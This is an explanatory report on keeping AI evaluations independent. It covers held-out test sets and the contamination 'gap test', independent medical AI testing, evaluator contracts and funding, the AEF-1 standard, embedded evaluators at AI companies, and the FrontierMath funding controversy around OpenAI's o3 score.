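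Random division makes the parts equally difficult on average, and the formula allows for chance differences between them. Often, though, the evaluator can't divide the items at random. The funder may have had its part for a year before anyone thought of holding items back, so the held-out part consists of newer items, perhaps from a different hospital. If these are harder, a model will show a gap even if its developer never saw any of the test.

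Other models can reveal how much of the gap comes from difficulty. The evaluator runs several models whose makers saw neither part and subtracts their average gap:

corrected gap = gap of the funder's model − average gap of the outside models

Suppose that the X-ray company has had 800 images since last year, and the custodian now collects 800 new ones. The results might be:

| Model | Shared part | Held-out part | Gap |
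|---|---|---|---|
| The company's model | 88.5% | 80.5% | 8 points |
| Outside model A | 84.0% | 81.0% | 3 points |
| Outside model B | 78.5% | 74.5% | 4 points |
| Outside model C | 86.0% | 81.0% | 5 points |

The outside models score four points lower on average on the new images, so the new images are probably harder. Subtracting those four points from the company's eight-point gap leaves a corrected gap of four points. Without the correction, a critic could have accused the company of twice as much inflation as the results support.

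The corrected gap also has a margin of error. If the four models' mistakes were unrelated, the margin would be about 4.2 points either way, so the remaining four points could be due to chance. But models tend to fail on the same hard images, so subtracting one gap from another cancels some of the random variation they share. If the results of any two models on the same items have a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks to about three points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

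The correction therefore also helps when items are expensive. If *k* outside models take the test, and *r* is the correlation between models' results, the number of items needed is the earlier figure multiplied by:

(1 + 1/k) × (1 − r)

With three outside models and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is two thirds, so the evaluator would need about 530 items in each part instead of 800. With one outside model and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1.6, and the evaluator would need about 1,280. In the second case, the correction is worth making only if there is reason to think the parts differ in difficulty.

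The outside models should be about as accurate as the funder's, because harder images may change the score of a very weak model, or of one that gets 99% of the shared part right, by a different amount. The outside models' makers must also have had no access to the test items, which is hard to establish if the items are public. Models that finished training before the items existed are the safest choice.

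If the test wasn't divided at random, one innocent explanation for a larger gap remains even after a careful correction. The new images may include many from portable machines, which the company's model reads badly and the outside models read well. The company's model would then show a larger gap even if seeing the shared part hadn't helped it. The evaluator can check this by comparing the gaps separately for portable and fixed machines.

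A gap also doesn't show what the funder did. The model may have memorised answers, or engineers may have adjusted it to quirks of the shared images while fixing bugs, as the contract allowed. The score on the shared images is too high in both cases, but only a record of what went into training could show whether anyone broke a rule.

### Biases that affect both parts

The gap test can't detect a bias that affects both parts equally. If 80% of the cases in the pool are clear, as in the earlier example, the model scores about 90% on both parts. The gap is zero, even though both scores are 7.5 points too high.

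A biased answer key has the same effect. If the radiologists who labelled the company's training data also write the key, both scores rise by three points. Keeping the held-out images secret doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the radiologists' habits from the training images.

A funder can also exploit what the two parts have in common. If all the test images come from one hospital and the company trains its model on other X-rays from there, both scores rise but the model's accuracy at other hospitals stays the same. The evaluator could detect this only by holding back images from other hospitals, and would then need outside models to correct for any difference in difficulty between the two parts.

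A score can therefore be badly inflated even when the gap is zero. A zero gap is still good evidence that the model didn't gain an advantage from having seen specific items, provided that both parts of the test were large enough and the held-out part didn't leak too.

### Independent test sets in medicine

#### Eye screening in England

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so the English health service regularly photographs the eyes of people with diabetes. Trained staff grade the images, and companies sell software that could do the first round of grading. University and hospital researchers invited 25 companies to have their software tested on images that none of the companies had seen.

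Fajtl and colleagues describe how the researchers shared a small sample with companies that signed a confidentiality agreement. The companies received 6,268 images from 1,000 screening visits, without the human grades, and had to delete them afterwards. The images came from an earlier period than the main test and from people who weren't in it. They were only for checking that the software could read the files and gave the same results on the researchers' computer as on the company's, so there was no gap test.

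The main test used about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in North East London. The software ran without an internet connection on a secure server at the hospital that runs the screening. The researchers stored the human grades elsewhere. According to Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), no company had used images from this dataset to develop its software.

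The eight products that took part detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of cases that needed a referral, and six of them exceeded the 85% that the screening programme expects of its human graders. They also flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of the cases in which the human graders had found no disease. A buyer needs both figures, since software can find nearly every case by flagging a great many people.

The platform stopped sellers from choosing the images or running the test, but they still chose whether to take part, and 17 of the 25 did not. This limits the main claim for the project, which the trade publication Digital Health put in its headline, *AI testing platform removes commercial bias for NHS use* (2025). The reasons Fajtl and colleagues list for withdrawals include a lack of confidence that the software would do well on their data. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that the eight that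 took part may be an unusually good selection.

They also acknowledge that the answer key may be biased. The key was the final human grade, but more senior graders checked every image in which the first grader saw disease and only a tenth of the rest. If the first grader missed disease in an unchecked image, the mistake stayed in the key, and software that found the disease was marked wrong. Keeping the test secret could not have prevented these errors.

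#### Whether to name the companies

*Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier American test of seven eye-screening systems from five companies. The systems found between 51.0% and 85.9% of the cases that needed a referral, and did worse than in the companies' own tests. But the companies had asked to remain anonymous, so buyers could not tell which products had performed poorly.

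Cleland and colleagues want evaluators to admit only companies that agree in advance to be named in the published results. They accept that this will deter some companies, and suggest publishing the list of everyone invited. Several of them worked on the English evaluation, which took this approach, so they are not neutral judges of it. Still, knowing which companies declined is of some use to a buyer, and a large buyer such as a national health service can require companies to take part before it buys from them.

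A later test in Tanzania applied similar rules. Four of the 26 systems initially identified met the criteria, agreed to take part and allowed open publication, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. The researchers tested the four systems on 2,068 photographs from 689 people, none of which the companies had used to develop their systems. Graders from the English screening programme, rather than the companies, supplied the answer key.

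#### The US regulator

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, leaves more to the company. Its nonbinding 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images recommends testing on data that are "independent and sequestered" from the development data. But the company may hold the test data itself, as long as a "firewall" separates its developers from the staff who run the assessment.

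The FDA discourages companies from using the same test data repeatedly, because the software may gradually become tuned to that data. It recognises that medical images are hard to get, so it allows reuse under certain conditions. The company should draw cases at random from a collection that grows over time, set a small fixed limit on how often it uses each case, and log every access to the data, including for tests whose results it never reported to the agency.

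A company that reuses data should also report separate scores for reused and new cases, which is a version of the gap test. The FDA acknowledges that the smaller groups have wider margins of error, but considers the trend useful as a sign of tuning. With 300 reused cases and 200 new ones, for example, the margin of error on the gap would be about 6.5 points either way, so a five-point gap in one test would prove little. A similar gap across several versions of a product would be more worrying.

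Some related requirements are binding. Companies that sell certain image-analysis software must describe in detail the test methods and datasets they specified in advance, according to FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). The law firm King & Spalding notes that the agency's 2024 guidance on planned updates to AI devices also set expectations for keeping test data independent of training and tuning data.

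In a draft from January 2025, the FDA proposed that product labels describe the development data and the test data separately, including the study sites. A hospital could then see whether the test images came from the same clinics as the training images. It still wouldn't know whether the company's firewall had worked. If an outside custodian held the test data, the hospital wouldn't have to rely on that firewall.

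### Testing without exchanging the model or the data

A developer may refuse to hand over a valuable model, and a hospital may be unable to hand over patients' images. Secure computing set-ups let them run a test anyway. In the simplest version that ITU describes, a trusted third party operates a closed environment:

1. The developer packs the finished model into a container, a software package that includes everything the model needs to run.
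2. The operator loads it onto a machine with no connection to the internet or to other developers' models.
3. The model receives the test items without the answers.
4. A separate program, which the model can't affect, compares the model's output with the answer key.
5. The operator releases only the scores.

The developer never sees the test items, and the hospital never sees the model. Error messages need care, because a detailed report of why the model crashed on one image could reveal what the image shows. The operator could also copy the model's behaviour by feeding it many inputs and recording the outputs, so ITU recommends logging every run of the model.

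If several hospitals have data, the model can be sent to each of them and only the results sent back, so patients' images stay where they are. But this federated version gives each hospital a copy of the packaged model, and someone has to make sure that every competing model is tested on exactly the same images.

Both versions depend on trusting whoever runs the machine. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, reduce this dependence by keeping the model and the data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator can't easily read them. Both sides can also check which program is running before they release anything to it. Flaws in the hardware or in that program can still cause leaks.

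Secure testing takes time. In the English eye-screening evaluation, between 96 and 460 days passed from a company's invitation until its software was installed and working. Several companies had built their products to run in the cloud and struggled to make them work offline. Fajtl and colleagues think that a secure cloud environment would have avoided many of these problems. But some cloud providers also sell AI models, so the evaluator should check that the provider has no product in the test.

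The largest language models are even harder to test this way, because they need a lot of specialised hardware and their developers rarely let anyone else hold a copy. An evaluator can get a contract that forbids the developer from storing or reading the questions, but can't easily check whether the developer complies. It is safer to treat every question sent to the developer's servers as shared from then on, and to hold back enough unused questions for the next test.

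## Setting the terms of ownership, publication, disclosure and payment

An evaluator can withhold half of a test from the funder only if their agreement allows it. A funder that owns every item can ask for the withheld half, and a funder that has to approve the report can keep out an embarrassing gap between the scores on the two halves. The best time to settle these terms is before the first test, when neither side knows how the model will score.

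### The agreement clause by clause

The table gives weak and strong versions of six clauses for the company that sells the pneumonia model and the evaluator that tests it.

| Clause | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The company owns all the items it pays for | The evaluator owns the items and licenses the shared part to the company |
| Access | The company gets copies on request | The agreement lists which items the company may see and who may see them, and the evaluator logs each access |
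| Training | Both sides understand that the company won't train on the test | A written ban covers every use except those listed, and states what follows a breach |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes with the company's consent | The evaluator publishes all results by a fixed date, and the company may correct facts and request certain kinds of redaction |
| Contributors | Contributors hear that the test has a sponsor | Before they agree to take part, contributors learn who pays, who will see their items and what those people may do with them |
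| Payment | The evaluator earns a bonus for a good result, or the company decides after each result whether to order another test | The company pays a fixed fee in advance, and the agreement covers several tests |

#### Ownership and access

Ownership matters most after the first results, when an owner can stop the evaluator from testing a rival's model on the same X-rays, or withdraw the test if its own model falls behind. If a funder insists on owning the test data it pays for, as OpenAI does with the problems it commissioned for FrontierMath, the evaluator can ask for a permanent licence to test any model on the data and publish the scores.

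People who help build a test can also lose the ability to use it. Adan and colleagues propose that participants in joint tests should be free to keep using the data and tools they helped build. They found no document that gave Kenya's institute this right in the 2025 exercise, though an unpublished agreement may do so.

Keeping test items strictly secret doesn't make up for a poor specification. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. When evaluators kept the items and their weights private, scores on most benchmarks came closer to customers' satisfaction, but on a few the gap widened, depending on which abilities gained credit under the hidden weights. A simulation can only suggest what to look for in real markets, but this one supports a clause that lets the evaluator publish what the test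 covers while keeping the items secret.

#### The ban on training

A ban that covers only training is too narrow, because engineers can exploit a test without training on it. It is safer to list the permitted uses, such as checking that the software can read the files, and forbid all others. The ban should also bind contractors and sister companies.

A ban deters only if breaking it is likely to cost more than it brings in. Suppose that training on the test would win the X-ray company one extra licence worth $60,000. The penalty has to satisfy:

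penalty × chance of proving a breach ≥ $60,000

If the evaluator has a 10% chance of proving a breach, the penalty must be at least $600,000. If a right to inspect the training records raises that chance to 50%, $120,000 is enough. Either way, a small evaluator may not be able to afford to sue a large developer.

A remedy that doesn't require proof of a breach is easier to apply. The agreement could allow the company to advertise only the held-out score if the score on the shared part is higher by more than a set number of points. An honest company that exceeds the limit by chance loses little, because the held-out score is the fairer estimate.

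#### Publication

A veto can inflate the scores that readers see even if every published report is accurate. Suppose an evaluator tests many models, all with a true accuracy of 82.5%, on 400 X-rays each, and the companies block every report with a score below that. Luck scatters the scores with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the average of the upper half lies 0.8 standard deviations above the true value:

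82.5% + 0.8 × 1.9 points = 84.0%

Redactions and delays can mislead too. If the company removes the separate scores for clear and difficult X-rays as a trade secret, hospitals can't reweight them to match their own mix of cases. If the evaluator has to wait until 90 days after the product's launch to publish, the company can sell it for three months using its own figures.

Developers have legitimate secrets, and some findings could help attackers. FAR.AI, a research organisation that does some work for AI developers, sets out a reasonable policy in *We are committed to transparency*. It may withhold a finding to prevent a clear safety harm, for example while a vulnerability remains unpatched, but not to protect a company from competitive harm. It has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

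Companies should also be able to correct mistakes. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* sets terms for an assessment service that tests systems on clinical scenarios. Applicants may correct facts but don't control ratings or conclusions. The assessors finalize the scenarios, the guides to expected answers and the scoring criteria before they see any output, so applicants can't renegotiate the scoring when they dispute a fact.

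#### What contributors are told

A radiologist might give up a weekend to write items for a public safety test, but not to help a company improve its product. Another might work for a competitor whose contract forbids helping that company. Both need to know the terms before they decide whether to contribute, because they can't take an item back once the company's engineers have read it.

If the funder wants to stay anonymous until launch, the evaluator can tell contributors the funder's name under a confidentiality agreement, or at least tell them that a developer whose models will be tested is paying for the test and will see the items. If the funder later gets wider access, the evaluator should ask contributors for their consent again.

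#### Fees and future work

It is easy to forbid a bonus for a high score. The prospect of future work creates a similar incentive, but it doesn't appear in the contract. Say the evaluator charges a flat $50,000 per test, and a harsh result lowers its chance of getting next year's order from 90% to 50%. On average, the harsh result costs the evaluator:

(0.9 − 0.5) × $50,000 = $20,000

An agreement for three annual tests, signed before the first, largely removes this incentive until the third result. An evaluator can also limit how much of its income comes from developers. FAR.AI caps its combined revenue from for-profit developers and charities acting on their behalf at 10% of its total.

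But a cap on revenue does not help an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to use the model. Adan and colleagues cite researchers who argue that people who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access, even without censorship. The agreement can reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access for a fixed period that ends well after the report comes out.

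### AEF-1

The closest thing to a common standard for such agreements is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI models, released it on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. It covers the practical conditions for a good test as well as conflicts of interest. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally have access to its internal workings. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and the freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. Dave and colleagues add that the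 conditions cover both pay that depends on the outcome and the recusal of people with conflicts of interest.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a standard's main rules on control and disclosure. Section 2.2 requires that the tested company "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly, including any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. The checklist also includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the tested company or a direct competitor. The standard therefore rules out control by the tested company but allows part-ownership by a competitor if the evaluator discloses it.

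A test can fail to meet AEF-1 without being biased. Adan and colleagues compared eight evaluations that had African evaluators with AEF-1, and none documented all of the minimum conditions. They think few academic evaluations anywhere would. They also point out that the organisations that drafted such standards mostly already had the infrastructure needed to meet them. Staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which all evaluate models, helped write AEF-1.

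#### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 ignores what other fields have learned about conflicts of interest. For example, the checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses people who have just left a company, recently consulted for it or hope to join it. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman's most striking example is METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock market listing. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the checklist question about simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers more than the checklist required. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably also covers a job offer. But a reader who looks only at the checklist would get the wrong impression.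 A question about the past four years and any current job talks would fix this.

Another gap is that Section 2.2 bars control by the tested company but doesn't mention the company's rivals, who may gain from a low score. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its evaluators in November 2026. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investor with a small stake may have none. Two American heart associations go further than AEF-1 in their rules for writing medical guidelines. Panel members with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

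Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also traces the funding of the Forum's twelve members. Many receive grants from charities whose donors have invested in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' holdings. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil investors' charities funded the organisations that inspect oil companies.

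The comparison is fair regarding the appearance of independence, but it is harder to say which way these donors would push the findings. Many of the charities exist partly because their founders fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and alarming results support their case. The same donor may therefore have a financial reason to want mild findings and a philanthropic reason to want harsh ones. Readers can weigh these interests only if the evaluator publishes both.

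Bak-Coleman's last major point is that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. A guaranteed period of access is meant to reduce that pressure.

People involved in the Forum had responded to the first article by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which prompted the second article. An open letter from the Forum in September had already gone further on some of these points, as described below.

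#### When disclosure reduces bias

AEF-1 relies on disclosure for many conflicts, but experiments suggest that disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in jars they saw from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Those rewarded for high estimates suggested higher values, and raised them further when the volunteers would learn about the incentive. The volunteers who learned about it discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates were worse than when the conflict stayed hidden.

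Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with their clients' interests. Advisers who would have to disclose the incentive turned it down more often, and their advice improved. This suggests that evaluators should have to disclose a client's terms before they sign, while they can still refuse.

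Readers' reactions to disclosure also vary. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less even when the methods were rigorous, so disclosure also penalised good research. In contrast, John and colleagues (2019) found that telling a medical journal's reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest hardly changed how the reviewers rated the manuscripts.

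None of these experiments involved AI evaluators, who work in teams and have reputations to protect, but the results suggest that reports should disclose more than a funder's name. If a report says that the company supplied a quarter of the X-rays and gives the model's score on those separately, readers can check how much the company's involvement mattered.

### Agreements between developers and evaluators in 2026

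In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. These evaluators mainly assess risks, so the company gains if they find that its model is safe or that its safeguards work. The terms of their contracts raise the same issues as the terms of a benchmark contract.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. It says companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them or pay them according to their findings. Under its conditions, a company may redact material only temporarily and only to protect certain interests, including intellectual property, privacy and security. The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that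 continues after an unflattering report. This partly addresses Bak-Coleman's concern about future work, although the letter doesn't expressly guarantee future access to the models.

#### Anthropic and Accenture

On the same day, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture will try to provoke harmful behaviour in Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, but said in its announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist.

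Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the arrangement seems to conflict with the Forum's condition on other significant business. But even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. As a heavy user, Accenture also suffers if the models are unsafe. The managers responsible for the relationship with Anthropic are probably under more pressure, because their careers may depend on keeping it friendly.

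#### Control over reports

Companies and evaluators then argued about publication. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two people who knew about the talks. Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

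Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. While new firms learn how its models work, it keeps the right to review and approve their reports. This is a veto, even if Anthropic means it to be temporary, so the contract should at least specify when it ends. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when the cuts are large.

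The two sides also discussed banning evaluators from working at two companies at once. The ban would protect secrets, but it would make each embedded evaluator more dependent on one client and prevent evaluators from comparing companies firsthand.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting employee-like access. METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

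A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research as evaluators. The evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays. An evaluator can refuse a delay, but may hesitate if it hopes for another assignment. If the contract set a maximum delay, the evaluator would not have to make that decision.

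A company can also keep a weakness out of a report by excluding it from the agreed scope of the evaluation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute the developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. If the list of claims is public before the work starts, readers can see when the report omits one.

### Ways of paying

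An evaluator's independence depends more on who can stop the funding and who chooses the evaluator than on where the money originally comes from. The table compares five arrangements.

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the evaluator | What a harsh result may cost the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The tested company | The company | The next contract and access to the model |
| A charity | The charity or the evaluator itself | Little, unless the charity or its donors have a stake |
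| A pooled industry fund | The fund's board | The goodwill of the industry as a whole |
| A clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Little, if the company can't influence later assignments |
| A government | A public agency | Political support and part of its budget |

Having the company pay is the easiest arrangement, and it puts the cost on the party that profits from the model. It is acceptable if others can check the test's results, the fee is fixed, and the company can't block the report. If others can't check the results, even a perfect contract leaves a problem, because the company can look for an evaluator with a reputation for leniency.

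Charities can pay for tests that no company would order. According to its fundraising page, Transluce gets about 20% of its funding from earned revenue and uses donations to put the public interest first when commercial incentives differ. But it hopes to turn that revenue into a sustainable business. An evaluator first funded by grants may therefore come to depend more on its clients, and should keep publishing the share of its income that comes from them.

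With a pooled fund, no single company can cut off an evaluator. If five developers each pay in $2 million and one withdraws, the evaluator loses a fifth of its funding, whereas it would lose everything if that developer were the only funder. But pooling doesn't help where the companies share an interest. All five may prefer tests that make AI look safe, so outsiders should hold most of the seats on the fund's board.

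In 19th-century Germany, owners of steam boilers formed associations that inspected their members' boilers, and these grew into the TÜV testing organisations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes the TÜV as a model and argues for creating trusted institutions for AI before the first disaster. Boilers are an easier case, though, because an explosion soon reveals an inspector's mistake, while an inflated test score may go unnoticed for years.

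*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes an intermediary between companies and evaluators that would provide accreditation and funding, because safety claims now rest on companies' own tests or on evaluators that companies select. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to companies, for instance by lot, evaluators couldn't win work by pleasing the company. An experiment on auditors in India tested a similar change. However, anyone who controls the clearinghouse's accreditation rules can shut out critical evaluators.

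Governments can fund tests from taxes or from a compulsory levy on developers, so a company can't withhold the money after a bad result. They can also test with classified information. But a government that wants its own AI industry to succeed has a stake in the results too, and a new administration may cut the budget.

A compulsory levy with independent assignment of evaluators is the strongest of these options for a test that many buyers will rely on. Until a system like this exists, an evaluator paid by a company can get part of the benefit from a contract that covers several tests, under which a third party holds the fees and releases them as each report is published.

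### What the law requires

Few laws specify how independent an AI evaluator must be. As Dave and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. The Act lets developers do this themselves. Signatories to a voluntary EU code of practice are also expected to use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for one without success. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on what such evaluators need, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report on their qualifications and independence.

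The AI Act is stricter about notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Software that diagnoses pneumonia would normally need approval from one. A notified body must be independent of the seller, others with an economic interest in the system, and the seller's competitors. This closes one of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. But the seller still usually chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

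In the United States, the main rules are state laws that cover only large developers of the most advanced models. California and New York require these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California also makes them disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require them to use any. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

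## FrontierMath, a benchmark paid for by a company it ranks

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred advanced mathematics problems. Epoch AI runs it and uses it to rank models from all the main developers, but OpenAI paid for it and owns its core problems. The original contract lacked several of the protections described in the previous section. Epoch AI has since published some separate scores for the problems OpenAI has seen and those it hasn't, so the case also shows how informative such scores are.

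Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* sorts the problems by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Only twelve sample problems are public. The answer is usually a large whole number or an exact formula, which a computer can check. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, He (2026) recalls that contributors to Tier 4 had to write problems whose answer was a single exact number of at least 20 digits or so. A model can't guess such a number, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is good enough, so a funder has little room to influence the grading.

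### The contract and what it kept secret

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI says it then approached several potential funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned all of them, and received the questions and answers for most of them.

Epoch AI kept the right to test any company's model on the FrontierMath problems and publish the scores, so OpenAI can't block tests of its rivals even though it owns the problems. But Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else, so an outside mathematician can't check the answer key without it.

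Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of presenting its new model o3 on 20 December. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives o3's score as 25.2%. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems. On the day of the presentation, Epoch AI added a sentence to its research paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

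More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems. They had signed agreements to keep them confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them, according to a contractor's online post that The Decoder summarises. Epoch AI later acknowledged that its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it didn't say which one. It told some of them, but many remained unaware. Mathematicians who objected to helping any AI company could have declined if they had known this.

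#### The promise not to train

Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised after the contractor's post in January 2025. Besiroglu said Epoch AI had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

Outsiders can't read a verbal agreement, and the two sides may remember it differently. As Besiroglu described it, the agreement covered only training, so OpenAI could have kept to it and still used the problems to choose between versions of a model. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. If that is right, it rules out both uses, but nobody can confirm it without OpenAI's internal records.

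OpenAI had a reason to keep its promise not to train on FrontierMath, because a developer that trains on a hard test can no longer use it to find out whether its models are improving. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

Besiroglu had described a held-out set that OpenAI hadn't seen, but Epoch AI said in a fuller account, also from January, that it was still finalising this set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive these questions too, but not the answers. When OpenAI announced its 25.2% score, nobody could have checked it on a finished held-out set.

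#### Critics and promises

The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and said that OpenAI had designed it to make its technology look more advanced than it was. He asked OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI and whether it had trained on the problems directly or indirectly. The requests were reasonable, and OpenAI hadn't answered Meyer's question about training when the article appeared. Marcus's accusation about OpenAI's motives is harder to support, but OpenAI did own the problems, have the answers, run the test, choose the settings and announce the result. A careful reader who knew this would have waited for Epoch AI's own test.

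Epoch AI acknowledged that it was responsible for not keeping its contributors informed. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It has kept its promise of public disclosure. It names OpenAI as the funder on its FrontierMath pages, and states in its reports on several OpenAI models how many of the problems OpenAI has.

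OpenAI later commissioned the harder problems that became Tier 4, whose held-out set is better protected. Of the 48 Tier 4 problems that were private at first, OpenAI has the questions and answers to 28, and Epoch AI withholds both for the other 20.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then about 10%

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested OpenAI's public release of o3, which scored about 10%. Three differences between the tests could explain the gap.

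One possible reason for o3's lower score is that OpenAI changed the model before releasing it. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* cites the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark and had tested o3 before its release. The foundation said that the public o3 was "a different model" and that every released setting used less computing power than the version it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI confirmed that the company had adjusted the public version to be faster and cheaper.

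The second difference is how much work the model did on each problem. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the launch that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computing power while answering. The results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure, which matched the one Epoch AI later found. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful "scaffold", the software that lets a model run programs and work through a problem in several steps.

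Later results on FrontierMath show that such differences can be large. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that tries several approaches to a problem at once and has other AI agents review the work. It solved 48% of Tier 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, solved 19%. Letting a model write more without such a system may help much less. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5's score on Tiers 1 to 3 rose only from 25% to 29% when it could write ten times as much text per problem.

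The third difference is the set of problems. OpenAI apparently used a version with 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later one with 290. On 180 problems, 25.2% is about 45 correct answers. Suppose that the later version contained all 180 of the earlier problems, and that o3 solved the same 45 but none of the 110 new ones:

45 ÷ 290 = 15.5%

Even under this extreme assumption, the change of problems explains only about 10 of the 15 points. The rest must come from something else, such as the model version or the amount of computing power used.

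Each of these explanations could be true whether or not OpenAI trained on the problems. Running the December version of o3 on held-out problems would be the obvious check, but OpenAI released a different version.

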